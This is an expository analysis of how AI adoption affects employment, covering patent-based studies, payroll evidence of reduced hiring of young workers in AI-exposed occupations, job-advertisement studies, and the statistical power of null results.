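Companies that use AI heavily often have growing workforces. Hale (2026), in *New report claims companies which embrace AI also add more workers (eventually)*, reports that employment at the companies using AI most intensively rose by about 10% in their first two years with it. Sellers like such figures because they seem to support the claim that AI doesn't replace anyone. But employment at these companies can rise while the occupation that uses AI shrinks.

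First, companies that adopt AI can take sales from their rivals, as Restrepo reports of firms that automate. Suppose two support companies each employ 100 people and handle 4,000 cases a day. One buys an AI assistant that cuts the hours per case by 30%. That company then lowers its price and wins 2,400 cases a day from the other.

| | Cases a day before | Staff before | Cases a day after | Staff after |
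|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with AI | 4,000 | 100 | 6,400 | 112 |
| Company without AI | 4,000 | 100 | 1,600 | 40 |
| Both | 8,000 | 200 | 8,000 | 152 |

The adopter's workforce has grown by 12% and its rival's has shrunk by 60%. Together, the two companies employ 24% fewer people to handle the same number of cases. Comparing them is misleading because AI also affected the company that didn't buy it. A researcher who made this comparison would conclude that AI is very good for employment, and an executive at the rival might reach the same conclusion and buy the assistant.

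Second, growing companies are more likely to adopt AI. A company that expects to expand has money for new software and may struggle to recruit fast enough without it. If AI had no effect on employment, but only companies already about to grow by 10% bought it, adopters would still grow by 10%. Researchers can check for this by looking at how fast adopters were growing before they bought the software, or by comparing them with companies that bought it a year or two later. Neither method accounts for sales taken from rivals, because the later buyers may be the rivals losing customers in the meantime.

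Third, a growing company can employ fewer people in the occupation that AI affects. In December 2024, Salesforce announced that it would hire 2,000 people to sell its AI products, while its support team was shrinking from 9,000 people to 5,000. The executives in the Federal Reserve survey expected routine clerical workers' share of their staff to fall by about two percentage points by 2028. If a company of 1,000 people has 100 clerks, grows by 10% and cuts the clerks' share from 10% to 8%, it ends up with 1,100 employees and 88 clerks. The company could truthfully advertise that it adopted AI and added 100 jobs, though it employs 12% fewer clerks than before.

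Some of those clerks may have moved into the new jobs, but Baslandze and colleagues doubt that this is usual, because large companies expect to lose most of the clerical work and small ones expect to add most of the technical jobs. A clerk who loses a job at an insurer would have to find one of the new jobs at a smaller company, and would often need different skills. To learn what happened to clerks, researchers therefore have to count all of them, including those at companies that never bought the software.

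## Employment in occupations where AI substitutes and where it complements

Economists can use census records to count everyone in an occupation, including people at companies that never bought AI software. Large payroll databases are nearly as complete for some kinds of employer. With data on enough occupations, researchers can test whether employment falls where a technology takes over the work and rises where it helps workers.

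### Patents and occupations since 1940

The longest test covers eight decades, almost all of them before generative AI. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) sorts American patents by their relation to each occupation. In the paper, a patent counts as automating if its text resembles the tasks workers do, and as augmenting if it resembles what the occupation produces. A 1976 patent for an automatic mail-processing machine is automating for mail handlers, because processing mail is their task. A 1999 patent for a method of strengthening fingernails is augmenting for nail technicians, because it gives them a new service to sell.

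The researchers used software that turns a text into a list of numbers representing its meaning to measure how close each patent was to each occupation. They took the occupations' tasks from a government dictionary of occupations, and their products from an index of about 30,000 job titles, to which the Census Bureau adds new titles that people write on their forms. They kept the closest 15% of matches and gave more weight to patents that later inventors often cited. The same patent can help one occupation and threaten another. For example, they classified a patent on storing confidential information as augmenting for computer scientists and automating for billing clerks.

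Most occupations with many augmenting patents also had many automating ones. The correlation between the two was 0.74 from 1980 to 2018, where 1 would mean that they always rose together. The researchers could still separate the effects because some occupations, such as machinists, had far more automating patents, while others, such as industrial engineers, had far more augmenting ones.

Occupations with 10% more augmenting patents gained new job titles about 2% faster, while automating patents made no detectable difference. This is some of the most direct evidence for the reinstatement effect, in which new tasks raise demand for labour. The researchers estimate that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 held job titles that the Census Bureau had added since 1940. That figure is rough because the bureau doesn't count how many people hold each title.

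Demographics and trade, as well as technology, affected the creation of new job titles. An ageing population created new kinds of personal service work, and competition from Chinese imports slowed the arrival of new titles in the occupations it hit.

The researchers compared employment across occupations within the same industry. Inventors may be drawn to occupations that are already growing, so the estimates in the table use only the differences in patenting that followed from breakthroughs two decades earlier. The last row is the sum of the two above it.

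| Effect on an occupation's employment growth per decade, in percentage points | 1940–2018 | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% more augmenting patents | +0.36 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| 10% more automating patents | −0.42 | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| 10% more of both | −0.06 | +0.24 | −0.23 |

Occupations that attract more patents of one kind usually attract more of the other, so the last row is the best guide to a typical occupation. Before 1980, occupations with more of both kinds grew slightly faster than others, but since then they have grown more slowly. The estimates for the earlier period are very uncertain (the effect of automating patents could be zero), and Autor and colleagues warn that their patent counts are too crude for firm conclusions about the change over time.

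The comparison holds each industry's employment fixed, so it shows which occupations grew relative to others, not whether technology created jobs overall. It also supports a narrower claim than AI companies usually make, because augmenting patents are those that improve or extend what an occupation offers its customers. A patent for software that drafts a support worker's replies would resemble the worker's tasks, so this method would probably class it as automating, even if the seller called the software a copilot.

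### Young workers since ChatGPT

The payroll study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues provides the most detailed evidence on generative AI. Its August 2026 version uses records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It follows the same firms throughout, so that workers at a company joining ADP aren't counted as new hires. The researchers ranked occupations by the OpenAI team's exposure scores and divided them into five equal groups.

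Employment in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The two most exposed fifths therefore had about 19% fewer young workers than they would have had if their employment had grown as fast as in the other three.

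The 19% is therefore a shortfall rather than a count of lost jobs, and nearly half of it comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Employment among workers aged 35 to 49 in the exposed occupations grew by about 10%, and the researchers found no comparable gap for any experienced group.

The gap has widened with time. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that it was 15% in July 2025 by the same measure. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates the figures monthly, and in October 2026 it reported that the decline had deepened, with faint signs of the same pattern among workers up to age 34. The pattern is clear among software developers and customer service representatives, where employment fell for the youngest workers and rose for older ones. Among home health aides, whose work AI barely affects,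 employment grew most for the youngest.

Such a decline barely changes total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, and 57% of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. An 11% fall in employment among that 57% removes about half a per cent of all jobs in the sample.

Since ChatGPT's release, young women's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI has shrunk by 4.5% a year, compared with 2.5% for young men. The lab attributes the AI-related differences mainly to the jobs women hold, since 44% of women in the sample work in the most exposed fifth of occupations, compared with 32% of men. But in the past year young women's employment also shrank by 3.6% in the least exposed fifth. AI can hardly explain that decline, so something else is making it harder for them to find work.

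### Less hiring, not more dismissals

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the decline to less hiring rather than to more people leaving. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave their jobs, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Hiring rates also fell, and a gap in those rates opened between young workers in more and less exposed occupations.

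In an age group this narrow, less hiring has a large effect within a few years. Someone who was 22 in November 2022 was 25 or 26 by June 2026, and the rest of the group had aged out or were about to. The number of young workers in an occupation holds steady only if employers keep hiring them. Most of those who had a job in 2022 may have kept it as they aged out of the group, while people who finished their studies later found fewer openings.

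This helps to explain why layoff records show so little sign of AI. However, Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of California unemployment claims in which Hyman and colleagues found suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed workers with degrees.

AI may not be the cause of reduced hiring. William Rodgers and Alice Kassens, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, describe a "low-hire, low-fire" labour market in which employers keep the staff they have. Such a slowdown would hurt young workers in AI-exposed jobs most even without AI, because those jobs more often require a degree and more of their recruits enter at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that they find a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, which weakens the explanation but doesn't rule it out.

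Base salaries grew at much the same rate in exposed and less exposed occupations, across age groups. This may be because employers are slow to change wages. Autor and Thompson argue that automating easy tasks raises pay and automating expert tasks lowers it, so the two effects might instead have cancelled out. The payroll data also leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

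All these comparisons are between occupations and don't show which employers use AI. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025) instead compared firms, using the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 firms. They counted a firm as having adopted generative AI if it advertised for people to integrate it. Junior employment at these firms then fell sharply relative to non-adopters. This ties the decline more closely to AI, although firms that hire AI integrators may also be reorganising for other reasons.

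### Automating and complementary use together

Exposure scores don't distinguish AI that helps workers from AI that replaces them, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude. For each occupation, they measured the total related use and how much of it was automating or complementary (their word for what Anthropic calls augmentation).

These measures overlap. Occupations with the highest share of automating use also attract far more Claude conversations, 0.73% of the total on average compared with 0.05% for the lowest group. If employment falls in such an occupation, the cause could be the style of use or simply its amount. The researchers therefore entered all three measures in one regression for each age group:

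change in employment = a + b₁ × automating use + b₂ × complementary use + b₃ × overall use + error.

The coefficient b₁ estimates how employment differs between occupations with more and less automating use but the same complementary and overall use. The table gives b₁ and b₂ as the percentage-point difference in employment growth for each standard deviation of use. An occupation one standard deviation above the average has more of that kind of use than roughly five in six occupations. The standard errors in brackets show the uncertainty, and an estimate less than about twice its standard error from zero, in either direction, could easily be due to chance.

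| Age | Automating use | Complementary use |
|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −9.8 (1.8) | +1.6 (2.1) |
| 26–30 | −3.6 (1.3) | +1.0 (1.9) |
| 31–34 | −1.7 (1.1) | +1.4 (1.5) |
| 35–40 | −1.4 (1.1) | +0.4 (1.4) |
| 41–49 | −0.8 (1.0) | +2.4 (1.0) |
| 50 and over | −0.6 (0.9) | +1.5 (0.8) |

In occupations where AI is used to automate work, employment has grown much more slowly for the youngest workers. The difference shrinks steadily with age and almost disappears among people over 40. If AI is the cause, it has substituted for beginners but not for their older colleagues, although both groups face the same software. A problem affecting a whole occupation, such as falling sales, would not easily explain this pattern, because older workers should then lose jobs too.

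The results for complementary use are much weaker. The clearest gain, 2.4 points for workers aged 41 to 49, is a quarter of the loss associated with automating use among the youngest workers. For workers aged 22 to 25, the effect could easily be zero. The study gives some support to the claim that AI complements experienced workers, but an employer or seller couldn't cite it to show that collaborative use creates jobs for beginners.

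The researchers repeated the analysis with three later releases of Anthropic's usage data combined. For the youngest workers, the automating estimate was −8.4 points and the complementary estimate was −1.0, which was again too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The estimate for ages 41 to 49 was 2.4 points, as before. This is a useful check on the usage data, but it isn't a second test of whether jobs changed because the employment figures are the same.

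When the researchers simply ranked occupations by each kind of use in the newer data, employment of young workers fell as automating use rose, but they call the pattern for complementary use mixed. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports the same contrast in its monthly figures. Part of the difficulty is that the two groups of occupations ranked lowest on complementary use average only 0.01% and 0.09% of Claude conversations, so comparing them with the top groups partly compares occupations that use AI with ones that don't. However, dropping the occupations with little use left the results much the same.

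### From a usage label to demand for workers

Anthropic's labels describe conversations, and the researchers use them as a proxy for AI's effect on demand for labour. The table suggests that, at least for young workers, this proxy works better for automating use than for complementary use. There are several reasons to be careful even about automating use.

The people whose conversations with Claude are counted toward an occupation may not work in it. A student who asks Claude to fix a program adds to the use recorded for software developers, and a customer who asks how to reset a router may add to the use recorded for support staff. Either kind of use could affect demand for those workers, but the effect would not come from an employer giving its staff an AI tool.

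The main results also use data that Anthropic released in March 2025 to explain changes in employment that began more than two years earlier, in November 2022. People find it easiest to hand over work that is standardised and easy to describe, and employers may have been cutting or outsourcing that sort of work anyway. Automating use would then be more common in the vulnerable occupations without having caused them to shrink.

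The results could also depend heavily on Anthropic's decision to count feedback loops as automation. Counting them as augmentation, as *The AI Skills Shift* does, would raise the complementary share of software development, where employment of the youngest workers has fallen sharply. That might blur the contrast between the two columns.

The labels also miss a kind of complementarity that mattered in the patent study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that usage data describe existing tasks, while the strongest complementarity comes from new products and tasks. If support staff begin selling a service that nobody could offer before AI, a record of how they draft replies would hardly show it. New kinds of work also take time to appear, so the weak result for complementary use after three and a half years does not rule out larger gains later, though it is not evidence that they will come.

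### Other explanations for the gap

Critics of the study point to trends that began before ChatGPT. Morgan Frank and colleagues, for example, found that AI-exposed jobs were already deteriorating. Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using firms they could follow back to 2018, confirm that the most exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic. Young workers' employment in those occupations rose by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed occupations by mid-2020, and has since fallen by about 30.

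The first 13 points of that fall undid the boom, and by November 2022 the exposed occupations were back roughly where they had been in 2018 and 2019. They then lost about 17 more points. A return to normal after the boom can't explain this later decline, but a slower change already under way before the pandemic could.

The timing of the declines also raises doubt about AI's role. In a February 2026 update, the researchers found that with their broadest set of controls, the declines became statistically significant only in 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab says that factors other than AI are likely to explain the earlier declines, which makes sense because few employers could have reorganised their hiring around ChatGPT within months. But the 19% shortfall is measured from November 2022, so it includes a decline that the lab doesn't attribute to AI.

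The researchers also checked whether other features of exposed occupations explain the gap. The table shows how far growth in young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged behind growth in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for each feature.

| What the estimate allows for | Gap among firms followed since 2018 | Gap among firms followed since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
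| Nothing | −17.9 points | −19.3 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet had suggested interest rates as an explanation, since they rose sharply from March 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The table gives this little support. The occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as those in construction, tend to have low AI exposure, so higher rates should have narrowed the gap. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) had already argued in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* that rates affect overall employment but poorly explain the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring. Their measure of sensitivity uses pre-2020 data and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it may miss some of the effect on office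 work.

Using online professional profiles and job advertisements, Peter Lambert and Yannick Schindler found that working from home accounts for much of the link between AI exposure and junior hiring. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a decline. They think the results differ because of the data, but that does not establish which data are better.

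The most serious objection is that education may explain much of the gap. Controlling for the share of workers with a degree halves the gap in the longer-running sample and cuts it by more than two thirds in the other, where it is no longer distinguishable from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Alternatively, AI may be good at exactly the written knowledge that degrees teach, in which case the control removes part of the effect it was meant to isolate.

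The data can't easily separate the effect of AI exposure from that of education, because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. In occupations where over 70% of workers have degrees, young workers' employment fell by similar amounts whether the occupation was more or less exposed. That counts against AI as the main cause for graduates, since employment should have fallen further in the more exposed occupations. In occupations where fewer than 30% have degrees, employment of workers up to the age of 30 fell in the most exposed occupations and grew in the least exposed. AI therefore looks like a better explanation for falling employment among young clerks and receptionists than among young graduates, whose difficulties have attracted more attention.

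Some further evidence favours AI as the explanation. Employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19% in the states with the highest Claude use per person, and fell least in states with low use. The high-use states may differ in other ways, such as having more technology companies, though the overall pattern remains when the researchers exclude technology firms.

The payroll sample also overrepresents large firms and exposed work, and it leaves out new companies. The American Community Survey, a large government survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, small enough to be due to chance, while the payroll data show 13.2 for the same period. The two sources agree closely in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points. They disagree in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed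 jobs for young people growing much faster than the rest. Revisions to the survey's population estimates explain part of this. Young people who would once have joined a bank or a software company may also now be doing office work for a school or hospital.

These objections make 19% a poor estimate of AI's effect. Part of the gap dates from before AI could have mattered much, and part may reflect a weak market for graduates. The age pattern where AI is used to automate work is harder to explain in these ways, so AI has probably had some effect on hiring. The estimates that allow for education, of 5 to 9 points, may be closer to the size of that effect, but they would be too low if the effect depends partly on what graduates know.

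### Job advertisements

If employers adjust by hiring less, the change should appear early in job advertisements. Zakerinia, Chen and Srinivasan (2025), in *Displacement or Complementarity?*, examined advertisements covering nearly all American vacancies from 2019 to March 2025. They had ChatGPT rate more than 19,000 tasks in over 900 occupations by whether generative AI could automate them. An occupation scored high on augmentation if it combined tasks AI can do with tasks that still need a person.

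*Enhance or Eliminate?* (SUFE Academic Newsletter, 2026) reports that after ChatGPT's release, job advertisements fell by 13% for automation-prone occupations and rose by 20% for augmentation-prone ones. The largest reductions were in finance and technology. Advertisements for automation-prone occupations also listed 7% fewer of the skills that AI can replace, while those for augmentation-prone occupations listed skills in using AI more often. Microbiologists and financial analysts are among the occupations with the most potential for augmentation.

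The score measures an occupation's mix of tasks, so it has little to do with whether workers use AI collaboratively. Financial analysts could delegate every exposed task to AI and their occupation would still count as augmentation-prone. The finding therefore fits the idea that AI does the least harm to jobs where it can take over only part of the work. This gives some support to employers who promise to automate tasks and keep their workers, but only in occupations where enough work remains for people to do.

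In a World Bank paper based on 285 million advertisements, Liu, Wang and Yu made a stricter comparison, between occupations with similar exposure to generative AI but different vulnerability to substitution. Wang, Wei and Wang (2026) report in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* that Liu, Wang and Yu found declines for the more substitutable roles. Because both groups have similar exposure, a bad period for office work alone can't explain the result.

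Goldman Sachs uses the same distinction to estimate effects on employment. Its economists combined a score for displacement with an International Monetary Fund index of how far a job still needs human judgement or presence. Customer service representatives and interior designers are both exposed to AI, for example, but designers have to visit the site and deal with unusual requests. Goldman Sachs estimates that augmentation added about 9,000 jobs a month in the year to April 2026, while AI's net effect was a loss of about 16,000 a month, which implies that substitution removed about 25,000 a month. The estimate leaves out jobs in building data centres and any hiring that results from AI making people richer.

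Job advertisements are an imperfect measure of hiring. AI makes them easier to write, and Emma Wiles and John Horton found that this can lead employers to post jobs they are less serious about filling. A 20% rise in advertisements may therefore mean a smaller rise in jobs. The extra advertisements could also hide part of the decline in automation-prone occupations.

Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) found that neither job advertisements nor layoffs in more exposed occupations responded significantly to the spread of generative AI, although the average American worker put the chance of losing a job to it within two years at 20%. Their measure doesn't separate substitution from complementarity. If advertisements fell by 13% in half of the exposed occupations and rose by 20% in the other half, the total would rise by 3.5%, and a study of exposure alone could easily miss both changes.

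### Both effects within one occupation

Dividing occupations into automated and augmented ones may be misleading. *Beyond the Binary* (Sigelman, Francis and colleagues, 2026), a Burning Glass Institute study, examined the skills that employers list in millions of job advertisements. It found that demand was 16% more likely to fall for skills exposed to automation than for ordinary skills, and 7% more likely to rise for skills exposed to augmentation. These differences are modest. If half of ordinary skills were losing demand, a 16% higher likelihood would mean that about 58% of automation-exposed skills were.

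The researchers also found that the jobs with the most automation had the most augmentation. Their example is project managers, whose daily work AI changes without eliminating the job. This agrees with the patent study, in which the two kinds of innovation tended to occur in the same occupations over eight decades. Together, the findings suggest that AI will often both replace and assist workers in the same job, and that the number of jobs depends on which effect is larger.

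Employers can also change what a job contains. Wang and colleagues had a language model read a sample of 9.4 million American job advertisements from January 2021 to June 2025 and judge which of the listed tasks generative AI could speed up substantially. This gave each advertisement its own exposure score, whereas most studies give each occupation one fixed score. The average exposure of advertised work rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and then partly recovered. For the period from the third quarter of 2023, the researchers attribute 52% of the decline to employers advertising fewer of the exposed jobs, 39.5% to employers changing the tasks within similar jobs, and the rest to both happening at once.

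Some of the movement probably had nothing to do with ChatGPT, since the rise came before it existed. Employers may also reword an advertisement without changing the work. But if part of the redesign is real, an occupation can keep all its jobs while losing the tasks exposed to AI, and a payroll study would show no change.

Wang and colleagues found that about 71% of the change in senior jobs came from shifts in the mix of jobs employers advertised, while in junior jobs, changes in the mix and in the tasks both contributed substantially. Beginners in exposed occupations may therefore find fewer openings, and the remaining jobs may involve different work. How much they learn from the new tasks, compared with the old ones, will affect how many experienced workers AI can complement in ten years.

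## Total employment and what the null results rule out

Employment of young workers has fallen in the American occupations most exposed to AI, but total employment is still growing. Employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026, and the government raised its figures for August and September by a combined 84,000, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026). Most studies of AI's effect on the wider labour market report a null result, meaning an estimated effect that can't be distinguished from zero. A null result is good evidence that AI has eliminated few jobs only if the study would have detected a larger loss.

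### Studies that find little effect

*What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 brief by Mahoney, McEntarfer and Wahal for the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, sorts occupations into fifths by their exposure to AI. It measures unemployment in each fifth with the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the US unemployment rate. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed fifth and by 0.85 points in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed fifth. The brief concludes that the labour market has weakened generally and that AI's effect on total employment is probably small. Its exposure scores date from 2021, before ChatGPT, so they may misjudge some occupations.

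The Budget Lab at Yale University runs a wider set of tests and updates them regularly. Its *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) found that the mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than in the past, but that the change had begun before AI came into wide use. Changes in employment and unemployment were unrelated to an occupation's exposure to AI or to measures of automation and augmentation. NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* reported that the share of workers in highly exposed jobs had stayed much the same since ChatGPT's release, and that unemployed people were no more likely than before to come from such jobs.

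Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds* reports that the lab still saw only modest effects in mid-2026, with AI changing the content of jobs more than their number. In an October update, the lab again found no clear link between AI use and employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). A review by the think tank Brookings puts the recent pace of occupational change close to the pace after 1984, when commercial computers spread, and after 1996, when the commercial internet did.

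These tests would detect a fall in customer support staff from 2% of all workers to 1%. They could easily miss the decline among young workers in the payroll records, because it amounted to only about half a per cent of the jobs in that sample and employment of older people in the same occupations grew.

*Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper, finds that employment and wages both rose between 2019 and 2024 in the occupations where AI is most useful, according to scores that Microsoft's researchers derived from Copilot conversations. But that period includes the pandemic hiring boom in office work and ends before AI agents became common, so it is a poor test of AI's effects.

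*The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) studies the group that many people expect AI to harm first. It uses the household survey for June to August 2026, when many new graduates were looking for work. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not count as unemployed added nearly two percentage points to the rate, but the increase in 2026 was still not significant.

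*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, groups graduates by degree subject. Those with the most exposed degrees were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying industries. Both papers could be right, because if a fifth of graduates had such degrees, a 5-point fall among them would lower employment among all graduates by only one point.

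Researchers in Denmark have better data because they can link workers' use of AI to records of their jobs and pay. A large study by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by SIEPR, found that adopting AI had changed workers' tasks and how they spent their time, but had not yet affected their employment, hours or earnings. Users reported saving only about 3% of their working time, and a small saving spread over many people is hard to turn into job cuts.

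Unchanged hours and pay for AI users don't show whether their employers hired fewer people. Comparing workplaces is more useful for that. Employment of young people fell in Denmark too, but the fall was not concentrated in workplaces that encouraged staff to use AI. This is some of the best evidence that something other than AI caused at least part of the decline there.

### How large a loss could go unnoticed

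A study's power is the chance that it will detect an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Bathroom scales, for example, have almost no power to detect the weight of a letter. If someone gets the same reading with and without the letter in hand, the letter may still weigh something, but it can't weigh five kilos.

Meng and Chen (2026), in *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?*, ask how large an effect on employment the null results could have missed. They use surveys in which American workers aged 18 to 64 reported using generative AI for 4.1% to 6.3% of their working hours between late 2024 and mid-2026. The workers said this saved them 1.4% to 2.2% of their hours, or about 36 hours for every 100 hours spent with AI. Meng and Chen then suppose that employers turned all of this saving into lower employment, which they call full conversion. At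 the top of the range, full conversion would mean 2.2% fewer jobs, or about 3.5 million in a country with roughly 160 million workers.

To work out what full conversion would look like in the null studies, Meng and Chen assume that each occupation's AI hours are proportional to an exposure score based partly on how people use Claude. More exposed occupations would then save more time and lose more jobs. Meng and Chen used the Current Population Survey to re-estimate two published comparisons of more and less exposed occupations, one by the Yale Budget Lab and one by the economist Bharat Chandar. They also ran the Budget Lab's comparison on years before generative AI existed.

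| Comparison | Employment growth in more exposed occupations, relative to less exposed | Range that the data allow | Largest loss allowed, per 100 hours of AI use | Full conversion, per 100 hours of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget Lab's, early 2022 to early 2026 | +1.3% | −5.0% to +7.6% | 39 hours | 36 hours |
| Chandar's, late 2022 to early 2025 | +0.6% | −4.9% to +6.3% | 45 hours | 35 hours |
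| Budget Lab's, early 2015 to early 2019 | +0.8% | −5.0% to +6.1% | – | – |

The percentages are approximate because the paper uses logarithms. Employers could have turned every hour saved into lower employment without these studies detecting it, because the data in both recent comparisons are consistent with even larger losses. The estimates for 2015 to 2019 are almost as uncertain, so much of the uncertainty comes from the survey and from ordinary changes in occupations over time.

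The figures in the first row imply that full conversion would have left the more exposed occupations about 4.6% behind the others. Given the width of the range, a study like this would detect a loss of that size only about three times in ten. The loss would have to be about 9% for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it, the level researchers usually aim for.

The studies rule out larger losses. If employers had cut a tenth of the jobs in the more exposed occupations while employment elsewhere held steady, the survey should have shown it. The data are also consistent with a sizeable gain, though the best single estimate is a small one. Full conversion is only just inside the range, so the result falls well short of proving that it happened.

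Meng and Chen's calculation depends heavily on which occupations use AI most. If AI hours were over 10% more concentrated in exposed occupations than they assume, the Budget Lab comparison would exclude full conversion. Their rough estimate, from 22 broad groups of occupations, suggests instead that AI hours are spread far more evenly than the exposure scores imply. In that case, full conversion would leave a gap of only about 1%, which this survey could hardly detect. They also made some of their choices after seeing the results, and they assume that displaced workers don't move into the less exposed occupations used for comparison.

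Unemployment is an even weaker test than employment. Most people who lose a job find another or stop looking within months, so they are no longer counted as unemployed even though the job is still gone. Meng and Chen estimate that 45% of unemployed people leave unemployment each month. In their model, if AI removed jobs at a steady rate, only about 3% of the jobs lost so far would show up as unemployment in an average month. The survey also assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked belongs to no occupation. The figures of 0.77 and 0.85 points are good evidence against mass layoffs in exposed occupations but poor evidence about hiring.

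The Danish records are more informative. Meng and Chen compare the largest fall in young people's employment consistent with the data, at workplaces that encouraged AI use, with the time that AI saved. On their assumptions, employers turned at most about 36% of the saved time into fewer jobs for young workers. The calculation assumes that the number of older workers didn't change, and that people who took up AI only because their employer encouraged it saved as much time as Danish workers did on average.

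More survey data could narrow the American estimates, but wider use of AI may help sooner. If people come to use AI for 20% of their hours, full conversion would eliminate several times as many jobs as it would at current use, and a loss that size would be much easier to detect.

### The missing white-collar jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which analyses job advertisements, and the non-profit group RAISE US looked for lost jobs in another way, by projecting the growth of American white-collar employment between 2005 and 2019 forward to 2026 (Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). The projection gives about 33.4 million jobs, 1.5 million more than the actual number of about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

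The researchers write that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place". This matches the payroll records, where the decline among young workers came mostly from less hiring. They also found that in industries where AI use is widespread, the share of job advertisements for entry-level posts was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed.

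That difference links the hiring slowdown to AI, but it is small. If entry-level posts normally made up 20% of advertisements, they would now make up between 18.4% and 19.4%. The industries that use AI most probably also include technology companies, many of which hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back.

The 1.5 million figure does not separate AI from other causes. Actual employment is 4.5% below the projection, so the gap would disappear if white-collar employment would have grown about two thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly than projected after 2019 even without AI. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of pandemic over-hiring as possible contributors. The timing also suggests other causes at the start of the decline, because white-collar employment has been falling since April 2023, only five months after ChatGPT appeared.

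AI could still account for much of the gap. If employers converted all the time savings that workers report into lower employment, there would be about 3.5 million fewer jobs, and office workers probably save more time than most workers. But the gap could have another cause.

Boak (2026) reports in *AI is plowing through the workplace* that RAISE US started with more than $500 million for education and training programmes to help workers move to new careers. Its case for that work is stronger if AI is displacing people. But its partners include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, and companies that sell AI have reason to prefer a smaller estimate of displacement.

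### Why the total can stay flat

Total employment could stay flat because AI has no effect on it, or because AI complements some workers and substitutes for others. In a Census Bureau survey cited by SIEPR, only 5% of firms said AI had affected their employment, and as many reported gains as losses. If those gains and losses are similar in size, they cancel out in the total, even though the people who lose jobs may not be the ones who get the new jobs.

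The net effect may also be too small to show up in the monthly job figures. Goldman Sachs estimated a loss of about 16,000 American jobs a month. The government's revisions to its August and September figures were larger, averaging 42,000 jobs a month.

When AI substitutes for workers in an occupation by reducing hiring, total employment can stay the same. For example, if 100,000 people work in customer support, a fifth leave each year, and employers replace nine in ten of those who leave, there are 98,000 support staff after a year and nobody has lost a job. The 2,000 people employers would otherwise have hired take jobs in shops, hospitals or building firms. Over several years, total employment depends largely on how many people want to work and how much customers spend, so AI can change which jobs people have without much changing how many people have one.

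AI may hurt these workers' pay, as it did for the graduates with the most exposed degrees. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment firm Apollo, found no detectable effect on employment across 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025, but it estimates that AI reduced real wage growth by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people used Claude most.

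This estimate is doubtful. The reduction reaches 24.3% for service workers, which is hard to attribute to AI, and the paper found no significant effect on top earners. Low-paid Americans received unusually large rises after the pandemic, so slower growth since then may be a return to normal. Base salaries in the payroll records also grew at about the same rate in exposed and less exposed occupations.

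Slow adoption is another reason total employment has stayed flat. About 20% of American firms use AI, according to the Census Bureau survey, and many of those use it for only one or two purposes. SIEPR compares this with personal computers. Firms invested heavily in them during the 1980s, but the economic returns became visible only in the late 1990s, after companies had bought suitable software, retrained staff and reorganised their work. AI is spreading faster than personal computers did, but much of the employment data in these studies dates from before agents were common, when workers mostly used assistants and chatbots.

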